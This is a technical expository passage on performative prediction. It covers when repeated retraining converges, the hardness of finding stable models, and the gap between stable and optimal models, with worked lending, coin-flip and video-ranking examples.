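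The proof disguises a game as a prediction problem. Let the model θ be a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, let the outcome be a list y = g(θ), and let the loss be ½‖θ − y‖². The gradient of this loss at θ\*, on the data that θ\* brings about, is θ\* − g(θ\*). A model θ\* is stable to within a tolerance τ if

(θ − θ\*)·(θ\* − g(θ\*)) ≥ −τ for every permitted θ

which means that no permitted change reduces the loss by more than τ, going by its slope at θ\*.

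Now take a game in which each of d players chooses between two actions, and let θᵢ be the probability that player i takes the first. Suppose that the first action costs player i more than the second by the ith entry of Aθ + c, where the matrix A describes how the players affect one another. The players are in approximate equilibrium at θ\* if

(θ − θ\*)·(Aθ\* + c) ≥ −τ′ for every permitted θ

Earlier work had established that finding such a θ\* is PPAD-hard even for a fixed tolerance τ′ of about 0.0147, and even when the absolute values in each row and column of A add up to at most 1. Anagnostides and colleagues then choose a population that responds to the model according to

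g(θ) = θ − (τ/τ′)(Aθ + c)

With this response, θ\* − g(θ\*) equals (τ/τ′)(Aθ\* + c). The stability condition is therefore the equilibrium condition multiplied by τ/τ′, so any τ-stable model is a solution to the game.

The response adds only a small term to the model's parameters, so ρ is at most 1 + τ/τ′, which is about 1.07 for τ = 0.001. The difficulty arises even though the loss is quadratic and the response is affine (a constant plus a linear function).

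As ρ gets closer to 1, the hardness result applies only to finding more accurate solutions, and very close to 1 the problem becomes easy again. Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and log(1/τ) if ρ exceeds 1 by no more than a constant times τ⁴. So the problem doesn't become hard exactly at ρ = 1, where the guarantee for plain retraining stops.

They also proved a lower bound that doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about PPAD. If a learner can only deploy a model and see what refitting returns, then for some populations with ρ only slightly above 1, every algorithm needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with d.

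These hardness results rely on worst-case populations constructed to encode a game, so they may not apply to real populations such as loan applicants. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model in ordinary strategic classification, and suspect that it may be easier. They prove hardness only for a variant in which the institution also sets the cost of changing features, for example through audits.

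### Mixing over past models

The hardness result concerns a single stable model. A learner that may draw at random from several models can avoid it, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows. The argument rests on external regret, a quantity from the theory of online learning. Suppose that the learner deploys models θ₁, …, θ_T in turn and sees one data point zₜ after each. Its external regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same data:

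Regret_T = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over φ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; φ)

An algorithm has no regret if Regret_T/T tends to zero for every possible sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary who sees each model before choosing the next data point. Gradient descent with shrinking steps has no regret when the losses are convex and the parameters are restricted to a bounded range.

The theorem concerns the uniform mixture of the T models, in which each is equally likely. If the loss is bounded and the algorithm has no regret, then for any distribution map whatever, and on average over the random data,

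average of Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ)) ≤ min over φ of the average of Risk(φ, D(θₜ)) + Regret_T/T

where both averages run over the T rounds. In other words, the mixture is stable to within the average regret.

To prove it, pick any competitor φ. In round t, the expected advantage of φ over θₜ is

Aₜ = Risk(θₜ, D(θₜ)) − Risk(φ, D(θₜ))

and its advantage on the one data point that the learner saw is

aₜ = ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; φ)

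Writing Aₜ as (Aₜ − aₜ) + aₜ splits the average advantage of φ into two parts. The first part, the average of Aₜ − aₜ, is sampling error. Earlier data determine θₜ, and zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so Aₜ − aₜ has mean zero given the past. These errors therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum also has mean zero. The second part, the average of aₜ, is at most Regret_T/T by the definition of regret. Since φ was arbitrary, this proves the theorem. For a single run, rather than the average over runs, the sampling error adds a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

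The theorem does not depend on the distribution map because the regret guarantee covers any adversary who reacts to each model, and a population that reacts to the model is a special case. The proof also does not assume that the same model always produces the same data, so a version of the theorem holds when people's behaviour depends on every model they have met so far. That version describes the sequence of models the learner deployed rather than a mixture for future use.

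In the threshold example, all it takes is to refit on all past data instead of only the latest. The best fit is then the average of all past outcomes:

| Round | Prediction, latest data only | Outcome | Prediction, all past data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
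| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

From round 3 on, the prediction is 1/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in even rounds. The swings in the prediction shrink toward zero, but the outcome keeps flipping because half of the models predict exactly the threshold and the other half predict slightly above it. The mixture therefore produces roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones. The best fixed prediction for those data is 1/2, which has a loss of 1/4. After 1,000 rounds, the mixture's loss is only about 0.003 higher than that.

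If the loss is γ-strongly convex and its gradients have norm at most G, refitting on all past data for T rounds gives an average regret of at most G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT). Here G and γ are both 2, so the bound after 1,000 rounds is about 0.008.

None of the models in the table is stable on its own. If the learner stopped retraining at round 1,000 and kept that model, every later outcome would be 0 and the model would look badly wrong. The mixture's performative risk is also close to the lowest possible in this example, but that isn't true of stable mixtures in general.

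Farina and Perdomo later proved that nearly stable mixtures exist without using a learning algorithm. They treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses a mixture and an opponent chooses a competitor φ. The opponent's payoff is the amount by which φ beats the mixture on the mixture's data. If the opponent has to reveal φ first, the player can choose a mixture consisting of φ alone, and the opponent wins nothing. When the loss is convex, the opponent can secure no more by moving second, by the minimax theorem. Therefore, for any positive tolerance, some mixture keeps every competitor's advantage below that tolerance.

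It may not be possible to reach zero exactly. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is −1 when θ is negative and 1 otherwise, and the loss is 1 + yθ. An equal mixture of a and −a is stable to within a, for any positive a. But at a = 0 both models are θ = 0, which always produces the outcome 1, and refitting would move θ to −1. The need for a convex loss is a more serious limit. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a competitor that beats it by at least 1/4. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

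A lender that used a stable mixture would also have to score each applicant with a randomly chosen model, so two people with identical files could receive different interest rates. That may be hard to justify to them, even if the average loss can't be improved. Low regret is also a limited guarantee, because it compares the learner with every alternative on data that the learner's own models brought about.

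### What retraining settles on

Stability alone doesn't tell a video site whether its model has learned which videos are good. Hardt takes up this question by splitting the outcome into two parts. For an item with features x, let the average outcome be

s(x) + b f(x)

where f(x) is the deployed prediction. If the outcome is the time a visitor spends watching a video, the stable signal s is the time they would spend if the site predicted zero. As before, the feedback coefficient b measures how much the prediction adds.

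Suppose that the site refits by minimizing squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. If the model is flexible enough to fit each x separately, the new prediction a for an item minimizes

(a − s − b fₜ)² + δa²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + δ)a = s + b fₜ, so retraining follows the rule

fₜ₊₁ = (s + b fₜ)/(1 + δ)

This rule holds even if the mix of items people watch changes from round to round, as long as no kind of item disappears from the data.

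At a fixed point, (1 + δ)f = s + bf, and so

f = s/(1 + δ − b)

Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every start if and only if |b| < 1 + δ. A site can always meet this condition by choosing a large enough δ. As before, adding a penalty lowers the influence ratio, here to |b|/(1 + δ). Hardt adds an account of where the predictions end up. If b is the same for all items, the fixed point is the stable signal s times a constant. When s is positive and δ is large enough for convergence, the model ranks items in the order of s.

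Plain retraining diverges when b = 1.2. For two videos with stable signals of 1 and 2, a penalty of δ = 0.5 makes the predictions settle at 3.3 and 6.7. The true watch times are then 5 and 10, so the model understates both by a third but ranks the videos correctly. The performatively stable model for plain squared error, s/(1 − b), predicts −5 and −10. Each prediction matches the outcome it would bring about, but the model ranks the better video below the worse one, so stability is a poor goal for a ranking when feedback is this strong.

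For yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks, the same update rule can apply to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a click to the probability of no click. It does so if the log-odds of a click are s plus b times the model's predicted log-odds. Hardt also extends the theory to language models trained on their own text.

Training partly on data that the model doesn't influence helps in a related way. According to *Partially Performative Prediction*, if these data make up a fixed share α of the total, the condition for retraining to converge loosens from ρ < 1 to (1 − α)ρ < 1. A lender that draws 30 percent of its records from branches that don't use the model would therefore meet this condition with ρ as high as 1.42.

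### Measuring the feedback from two updates

Two updates are enough to recover b. Subtracting the update rule for one round from the rule for the next cancels s and leaves

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = (b/(1 + δ)) × (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

so b is 1 + δ times the ratio of two successive changes. The stable signal is then (1 + δ)fₜ₊₁ − b fₜ. This works even when retraining diverges, because it needs only that the model moved.

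For the bank whose estimate of the default rate went from 10 percent to 14 and then 16, the changes were 4 and 2 points, so b is 0.5. The stable signal is 14 − 0.5 × 10 = 9 percent. The bank could not have worked this out from a single round of data. It can also move directly to the stable estimate of 18 percent without further retraining.

The method works only if nothing else changes between updates. Suppose a recession adds 2 points to the stable signal before the second refit. The estimates are then 10, 14 and 18. Because the two changes are equal, the bank would conclude that b is 1 and that no stable estimate exists. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer identifies the feedback when s or b varies over time. Sampling noise also causes trouble, especially late in training, when the bank has to divide one small, noisy change by another.

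### Does quality win in the end?

Hardt concludes from the theory that repeated retraining will eventually settle on item quality, even if a click depends 90 percent on the model's display ranking and only 10 percent on quality. The arithmetic supports this when the feedback is equal for all items. Let q be an item's quality, and set s = 0.1q and b = 0.9. Without any penalty, the fixed point is 0.1q/(1 − 0.9) = q. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

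A site that cares only about the ranking can allow much stronger feedback by normalizing the model. After each refit, it divides all predictions by their overall length ‖f‖, the square root of their average squared value, which keeps their proportions and discards their scale. The update becomes

fₜ₊₁ = s + b fₜ/‖fₜ‖

The feedback term now has length b in every round, however large the predictions were, while the stable signal adds the same push in the same direction each time. Let φₜ be the angle between the predictions and the stable signal. Hardt proves that for any b of zero or more

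tan(φₜ/2) ≤ (b/(‖s‖ + b))ᵗ × tan(φ₀/2)

unless the model starts out pointing in exactly the opposite direction. With ‖s‖ = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the factor is again 0.9. A model that starts at a right angle to quality, and so knows nothing about it, is within about 11 degrees after 22 rounds.

Both results need every item to gain equally from a high prediction. Real items probably don't. A video with a striking thumbnail may gain a lot from a prominent place, while a lecture on tax law attracts the same few viewers wherever it appears. Hardt allows b to differ between items, in which case the fixed point is

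f(x) = s(x)/(1 + δ − b(x))

and the predictions are no longer proportional to s.

Strong feedback can make a retrained model rank items in the wrong order. Suppose item A has a stable signal of 0.5 and a feedback coefficient of 0.2, while item B has a stable signal of 0.4 and a feedback coefficient of 0.5. A is the better item because its stable signal is higher. Without a penalty, the prediction for A settles at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the prediction for B at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so retraining converges to a stable model that ranks B first. More data won't correct the order, because both predictions match the outcomes they bring about.

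A penalty of δ = 1 restores the order, with A at 0.278 and B at 0.267, but the margin is now so thin that noise could easily reverse it. In general, a larger penalty makes the differences in b matter less. Any δ above 0.7 is enough here, but the site can't know that without knowing s and b. Normalizing the two predictions so that their squares add up to 1 doesn't help in this example, because they settle at about 0.62 for A and 0.79 for B. A site could instead estimate b separately for each item from two updates, if it has enough data on each.

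Even with equal feedback, the stable signal s is whatever part of the outcome the model doesn't influence, which isn't necessarily quality. If people click on misleading titles wherever they appear on the page, s includes the appeal of those titles, and retraining will recover it as reliably as it would recover quality.

### Why the affine case is both easy and hard

Hardt's results seem to conflict with the hardness proof, since both concern squared error and an affine response. The penalty explains part of the difference, because Hardt's method converges to the fixed point of the penalized objective, while Anagnostides and colleagues ask for a model that is stable under the original loss. They warn that adding enough regularization to force ρ below 1 can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

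The rest of the difference comes from the bounds on the parameters. Suppose that retraining turns a list of parameters θ into a + Bθ, where B is a matrix. Without bounds, a stable model satisfies

(I − B)θ = a

where I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary system of linear equations. A computer can solve it quickly for any strength of feedback, unless I − B has no inverse. The learner doesn't even have to know B in advance, because d + 1 refits usually reveal it, just as two refits reveal b for a single number.

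The hardness proof restricts every parameter to the range from 0 to 1, so in a stable model each parameter is at 0, at 1 or in between. If we knew which parameters were at which limit, we could again find the rest by solving a linear system. But with d parameters there are 3ᵈ possible patterns, which is about 59,000 for ten parameters and more than 10⁴⁷ for a hundred. Anagnostides and colleagues' result means that no known method finds the right pattern quickly in the worst case.

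Which version applies depends on the problem, since the weights of a scoring formula can often take any value, but probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. In the linear theory, a bank with b = 1.2 and a stable signal of 9 percent has a stable estimate of −45 percent, which is easy to calculate but useless as a probability.

### Several models retrained at once

Most lenders share their borrowers with other lenders. If one bank's high interest rate pushes a customer towards default, the consequences appear in the other creditors' data. Suppose two banks each have a stable signal of 1, feedback of 0.6 from their own prediction and feedback of 0.5 from the other bank's. If either bank froze its model, the other's retraining would converge, with its error shrinking by 40 percent each round. If both start at zero and retrain together, their predictions go 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31 and keep growing without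 limit, because each bank faces a combined feedback of 1.1.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a general condition for such groups. They collect the influences in a matrix Γ. Its entry Γᵢⱼ limits how far learner i's best model can move when learner j's deployed model moves by one unit, and it equals the effect of j's model on i's gradient divided by the curvature of i's loss. If dₜ lists the learners' distances from their stable models after t rounds, then

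dₜ₊₁ ≤ Γdₜ

in every entry, and so dₜ is at most Γᵗd₀. The powers of Γ shrink to zero when its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In that case there is exactly one set of jointly stable models, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. For a single learner the condition reduces to the familiar ρ < 1. For the two banks the spectral radius is 1.1.

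Tracking who influences whom can show that retraining converges in cases where a single overall measure of influence cannot. An earlier condition, from Narang and colleagues (2023), combined all the influences into one number. Suppose nine lenders form a ring in which each responds only to the next, with strength 0.5. The matrix of influences has a spectral radius of 0.5, so retraining converges quickly. The earlier condition's number is 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, which is too high to guarantee convergence.

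Even below the threshold, retraining may move a model further from its stable point before bringing it closer. Suppose two banks each have feedback of 0.5 from their own model, and the first also responds to the second with strength 5. The spectral radius is still 0.5. But if the second bank starts one unit from its stable model and the first starts at its own, the first can be 5 units off after one round and 3.75 after three. Someone who saw only those rounds might think the system was diverging.

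Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct problems in which every learner that relies on its own history has an expected excess loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The data in these problems depend on a hidden sign, plus or minus, which noise obscures. When the spectral radius is 1 + h, they set the noise variance in proportion to 1/h, and their proof covers about 1/(2h) rounds, or about 50 rounds at a radius of 1.01.

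This is weaker evidence for a threshold than it looks, because the noise alone is enough to produce the loss. If we remove all feedback from the construction and keep the noise, the sign is just as hard to detect, and a wrong guess still adds at least as much loss per round as in the proof. The convergence theorem assumes exact refits without noise, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The example of the two banks shows only that plain retraining can diverge once the spectral radius exceeds 1.

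Penalties work here as they do for one learner. If both banks in the first example add a quadratic penalty that raises their curvature from 1 to 1.2, the spectral radius falls from 1.1 to 0.92 and retraining converges, though to different models. It would be difficult for the banks to know in advance that they needed the penalty, because each entry of Γ describes how one bank's data would change if another bank changed its model, and a recession that hits both banks can change their data in much the same way.

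*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that the theorem on mixtures also extends to several learners, with no condition on Γ. If every learner runs a no-regret algorithm and the losses are bounded, the mixture over their joint history is stable to within the largest of their average regrets. In that mixture, all learners use their models from the same past round, so competing banks that wanted to deploy it would have to agree on which round to draw for each applicant.

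## Why the model that retraining settles on need not be the best one

Retraining can converge quickly to the only stable model even when deploying another model would result in a lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues show how this happens in a small example.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

A forecaster predicts the flips of a biased coin. Before each flip the forecaster sees a feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and predicts that the chance of heads (Y = 1) is 1/2 + θX. The actual chance is

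1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the bias the coin would have without a forecast and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is the squared error. For positive ε the forecast is self-fulfilling.

If the actual chance of heads is p and the forecast is q, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is the variance of the flip, which remains even when the forecast matches p exactly. The second is the squared error in the probability. For a candidate φ on the data that θ brings about, this gives, for either value of X,

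Risk(φ, D(θ)) = 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − φ)²

Retraining holds θ fixed and chooses φ, so it can change only the last term. The best choice is φ = μ + εθ, and the retraining rule is

θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ

The stable model is the one that this rule leaves unchanged, θ = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimal model, we have to set φ equal to θ before minimizing, so that the choice affects all the terms:

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

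The slope of this curve is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ. For ε below 1/2, the curve is lowest where the slope is zero, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). This equals the value that retraining settles on only if ε or μ is zero.

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. Retraining from 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and tends to 0.25, while the optimal model is 1/3:

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | 75% | 83.3% |
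| Actual chance of heads when X = 1 | 75% | 76.7% |
| Variance of the flip | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Squared error in the probability | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

When X = −1 the figures are the mirror image, with tails in place of heads.

The optimal model overstates the coin's bias because doing so makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. The resulting drop in variance is larger than the loss added by predicting the wrong probability.

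Retraining on fresh data would lead the forecaster away from the optimal model. After predicting 83 percent and seeing 77 percent, the forecaster refits and gets θ = 0.267. On the data already collected, this appears to lower the loss from 0.1833 to 0.1789. But once the forecaster deploys the new model, the coin becomes less biased and the loss rises to 0.1860. The next refit again appears to lower the loss slightly, but after deployment the loss rises to 0.1872, and further retraining moves it towards 0.1875.

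With self-negating feedback, the optimal model errs in the other direction. If ε is −0.2, the stable model correctly predicts 66.7 percent, while the optimal model predicts 64.3 percent when the actual probability is 67.1 percent. A higher forecast would bring the coin closer to even and make it harder to predict, so the forecaster does better by predicting slightly too low.

The earlier example with the outcome 1 + bθ had no such gap, because the outcome had no chance variation and the stable model predicted it exactly.

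### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts. Suppose that φ is the deployed model and its owner is considering a switch to θ. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures learning, meaning how well θ fits the current data. The term in brackets measures steering, meaning how much the loss changes when the data shift from those φ produces to those θ produces.

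For the move from the stable coin model to the optimal one, the calculation is:

| | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: change the model, keep the data | 0.1875 | 0.1944 | +0.0069 |
| Steering: keep the new model, let the data respond | 0.1944 | 0.1833 | −0.0111 |
| Total | 0.1875 | 0.1833 | −0.0042 |

A retrainer considers only the first row and rejects the move. The same happens at every stable model, because by definition no other model has a lower loss on the data that the stable model produces. Any improvement on a stable model must therefore come from steering.

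The steering term is a difference between two losses and, despite its name, does not require intent. A forecaster who picked θ = 1/3 by accident would get the same gain.

### How far apart the two models can be

An optimal model is usually much harder to find than a stable one, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, so a stable model would be a useful substitute if it were always close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between them:

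‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so moving a data point a distance r changes its loss by at most Lr.

The proof amounts to comparing learning with steering. Let d be the distance between the two models. On the data from the stable model, the loss is lowest at that model and curves upwards at least as fast as γ requires, so moving to the optimal model worsens learning by at least γd²/2. The data move by at most εd, so steering can gain at most Lεd. The optimal model has a performative risk no higher than that of the stable one, which means that the gain must cover the cost:

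γd²/2 ≤ Lεd

Dividing by γd/2 gives the bound. It holds for every stable model and every optimal one, whether or not ρ is below 1.

The bound is reassuring when the model has little influence, because the distance shrinks to zero along with ε. The difference in loss can shrink even faster. In the coin example, reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.02 cuts this difference from 0.0042 to less than 0.00002. In Perdomo and colleagues' plot of the performative risk for the two-feature version of their simulated lender, the stable model was also close to the optimal one at a small ε.

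Adding a suitable quadratic penalty extends the guarantee to losses that are convex but not strongly convex, such as the straight-line loss that made retraining alternate forever. If ε is below 1 and the parameters lie in a region of width 1, retraining with the penalty settles on a model whose performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by an amount of order √ε/(1 − ε).

With stronger influence the bound can be too loose to be useful, because L is a worst case over every permitted model. If θ in the coin example may range from 0 to 1, L and γ are both 2. The bound then allows a distance of 0.4, when the actual distance is 0.083. A companion bound on the difference in loss is

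2Lε(M + Lε)/γ

where M limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. Here M is 3 and the bound is 1.36, but the worst model in the permitted range has a performative risk of only 0.45. The guarantee therefore excludes nothing.

A better retraining algorithm wouldn't close the gap between the stable and optimal models. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026), which studies a robust form of retraining, describes this gap as intrinsic to the problem and independent of the algorithm.

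### When the stable model is the worst one

The coefficient of θ² in the coin's performative risk is 1 − 2ε. If ε exceeds 1/2, this is negative and the curve is concave, shaped like a dome instead of a bowl. Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show that performative risk can be concave even when the loss is strongly convex and ρ (which equals ε here) is below 1. The squared error on any fixed set of data is still bowl-shaped, so retraining proceeds normally and does not reveal that the performative risk is concave.

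A small change to the example shows how bad the result can be. Suppose that the coin has no bias of its own, so that μ = 0, and let ε be 0.75 and θ lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Then

PR(θ) = 1/4 − θ²/2

Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to θ = 0. The forecaster then predicts a 50 percent chance of heads for every flip, 50 percent of flips come up heads, and the loss is 0.25, the highest for any permitted θ. With θ = 1/2, the forecaster would predict heads with certainty whenever X = 1, heads would come up 87.5 percent of the time, and the loss would be 0.125. With θ = −1/2, the forecaster would predict tails with certainty instead, and the loss would be the same. Retraining from either of these models would eventually double the loss.

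The size of the gap has no general limit. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that for any curvature γ and any gap, however large, there is a problem with a single stable model whose performative risk is the highest possible and exceeds the lowest by at least that gap. With one parameter, their construction has the outcome y = εθ and the loss −βθy + γθ²/2, so that

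PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

The stable model is θ = 0. When ρ is above 1/2, the coefficient is negative, so the loss is highest at θ = 0. The wider the permitted range of θ, the lower the loss at its edges. For ρ between 1/2 and 1, the convergence theorem still applies and guarantees that retraining reaches the worst model.

The distance bound doesn't help in this case. If θ can range from −R to R, then L is βR and the bound is 2ρR. When ρ is above 1/2, the bound is more than R, so it excludes no permitted model, because they are all within R of the stable one.

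Miller and colleagues also show that performative risk is convex for ρ up to 1/2, which is half the limit for retraining, under one further condition. Deploying a weighted average of two models must produce data that are no harder for any fixed model to predict than a mixture of the two models' data in the same proportions. Convexity means that the performative risk has no separate valleys in which a search could get stuck.

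Convexity doesn't make stable models optimal, however. In another of their examples the forecast affects only how widely the outcome varies. The outcome has a fixed mean m and a standard deviation of ε times the forecast, as might happen if a high price forecast attracted speculators. With half the squared error as the loss,

PR(θ) = ½[(m − θ)² + ε²θ²]

Refitting always returns the mean, m, so the stable forecast is m for any ε. The optimal forecast is m/(1 + ε²). If m is 10 and ε is 0.4, the stable forecast of 10 has a loss of 8, while a forecast of 8.6 has a loss of 6.9 because it makes the market less volatile. The gap in loss grows with the square of m.

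Checking forecasts against outcomes wouldn't expose a bad stable model. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a predictor can match outcomes perfectly on average, within every group and at every level of prediction, and still explain none of the variance in outcomes. Such a predictor can also have the highest performative risk of any predictor. A simple example is a forecaster who predicts 50 percent for every coin flip.

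These are constructed examples, and there is little evidence of how often retraining does so badly in practice. Miller and colleagues used the simulated lender to compare retraining by gradient steps with methods that search for the optimum directly. The direct methods were clearly more accurate even at ε = 0.0001, which the researchers take as evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones. But at that value applicants shift their features by only a ten-thousandth of the model's weights, so the data hardly depend on the model. The stable and optimal models should therefore be nearly the same, and slow training is a more likely explanation for the difference in accuracy.

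*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* lists as an open question which conditions on the distribution map would make stable models optimal. If these conditions were known, model owners could tell when to rely on retraining.

### Who gains from a lower loss

An owner who could find the optimal model might still have reason not to use it, because a gain from steering may come from making people more predictable, which isn't necessarily good for them. Suppose heads in the coin example means graduating from school, and X is a student's earlier record, strong or weak. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the strong students' chance of graduating from 75 to 76.7 percent and lowers the weak students' chance from 25 to 23.3 percent.

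The effect can be much larger for the bank whose borrowers default at a rate of 9 percent plus half the predicted rate. If the bank measures squared error on individual loans and predicts a rate q, its performative risk is 0.09 + 0.32q. The optimal prediction is therefore zero. In this case the borrowers gain from steering too, because 9 percent of them default, compared with 18 percent under the stable model.

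In a riskier group with the same feedback, 40 percent would default if the bank predicted no risk. The performative risk is 0.4 − 0.3q. The stable model predicts a default rate of 80 percent, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 100 percent, and 90 percent default. The loss falls from 0.16 to 0.10 because near-certain default is easier to predict. But the model is optimal only by the loss its owner chose. A tenth of the group are worse off because they now default, and the bank is probably worse off too, since it loses money on defaults.

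Miller and colleagues describe an even starker case, in which the average outcome always equals the prediction and outcomes vary more widely when the prediction is high. Every model is then stable, and the optimal one correctly predicts zero for everyone. Miller and colleagues compare such self-fulfilling predictions to telling a student that a good exam result is unlikely, which may discourage the student from studying.

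How much a model's owner can gain from steering people depends on how strongly the model's predictions influence them. Researchers have tried to measure this influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without it to a price taker in economics, which has to accept the market as it is. A firm with influence can change the market to suit its own objective.

Adapting to a model can also burden people in ways that its loss doesn't measure. If applicants can improve their scores without becoming safer borrowers, a bank may protect itself by demanding higher scores, and even creditworthy applicants then have to spend effort or money to qualify. Researchers call this the social burden. The usual assumption is that applicants are perfectly rational. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, this one leads to the optimal rule with the highest social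 burden.

One reply to the objection is that the owner can choose a different loss. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts squared error with the loss 1 − y, where y = 1 is a good outcome. The second loss ignores accuracy and rewards only good outcomes. If the bank used this loss, counting repayment as the good outcome, it would predict no risk for either group, and the default rates would be 9 and 40 percent. But its predictions would no longer distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones, so a practical loss would have to combine accuracy with welfare.

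Changing the loss has no effect, however, if the owner keeps relying on retraining. Miller and colleagues consider adding a penalty that depends on the outcomes, such as one that grows as the default rate moves away from a target. Each refit takes the outcomes as given, so the penalty is the same for every candidate and can't affect the choice between them. The bank would still end up at 18 and 80 percent. To act on the penalty, the bank has to know how borrowers would respond to predictions it hasn't yet made.

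Kim and Perdomo show how an owner could learn enough about those responses from an experiment. The owner assigns decisions at random and records each person's features, the decision and the outcome. An algorithm uses these records to build a predictor that estimates each person's chance of a good outcome under each possible decision. The owner then picks a loss and chooses the decision with the lowest estimated loss for each person. The same predictor works for many losses, including ones that conflict, so the owner can compare objectives without retraining. The number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of losses.

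The method requires a limited set of possible decisions, each of which may affect a person's outcome but not their features, so it doesn't cover applicants who change their features to get a better score. Random assignment is also a lot to ask in lending, because some borrowers would pay a higher interest rate just so the bank could learn from them.

The owner still has to decide which outcomes count as good, even when aiming only for accuracy. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024), which models people who interact on a network, finds that accuracy and social welfare can conflict, and that when predictions have a strong influence, equally accurate predictions can lead to different levels of welfare. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail and a forecast that it will survive can each come true, but depositors keep their savings only if the bank survives.

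## What fresh labels correct and what they only confirm

A label is a recorded outcome or rating, such as a loan default or a click. Fresh labels are the ones an owner collects after deploying the current model. Whether they correct an error depends on where the error comes from.

| Error | Do fresh labels expose it? | What reduces or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error on current data | Yes | More labels |
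| Staleness after an outside shift | Yes | Recent labels |
| The model's own contribution to the outcome | No | Comparing labels from different models |
| Outcomes that other models would have produced | No | Deploying those models, or knowing how people respond |
| A measured outcome that differs from the wanted one | No | Measuring the wanted outcome |

The bank whose default rate is 9 percent plus half the rate it predicts has settled on an estimate of 18 percent. Increasing the sample from 400 fresh loans to 40,000 removes most of the sampling error, reducing the standard error from about 1.9 percentage points to about 0.2. But half of the 18 percent comes from the bank's own interest rates, and a more precise estimate of the total doesn't separate that half from the rest.

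Fresh labels also show when a model is out of date. If a recession adds 2 points to the stable signal, defaults rise to 20 percent and the bank sees that its estimate is too low. Each time it refits, it charges more and defaults rise again, so its estimates go from 20 to 21 to 21.5 percent and approach 22. The bank ends up with a correct forecast, but only half of the 4-point rise came directly from the recession. The rest came from the bank's higher charges.

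To measure its own contribution, the bank would have to compare labels from at least two models, as in Hardt's method of recovering the feedback coefficient from two updates. A bank that only refits to the latest data never makes that comparison. It also can't learn from loans made under a forecast of 18 percent that a forecast of zero would have halved the default rate. Some decisions leave no label at all, as when a bank rejects an applicant and never learns whether that person would have repaid.

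The last error in the table would remain even if the bank could try every model. Suppose the bank wants to avoid causing hardship but records only defaults. It then counts a borrower who sells a car to keep up the payments as a success. More labels make the bank better at predicting defaults, but they don't record hardship among borrowers who repay.

### Why a stable model passes every test

A video site fills its front page each month with either short clips or documentaries, and wants viewers to say that the videos were worth watching. Producers put most of their effort into whatever the site promotes. Viewers can find the other kind by searching, so the site collects ratings of both:

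| | Approval of clips | Approval of documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Site promotes clips | 50% | 40% |
| Site promotes documentaries | 30% | 60% |

While the site promotes clips, all its ratings come from the top row, where clips lead by 50 percent to 40. Collecting more of these ratings only increases confidence in that lead. But the site is choosing between 50 percent approval if it promotes clips and 60 percent if it promotes documentaries, and it can't measure the 60 percent until it promotes documentaries.

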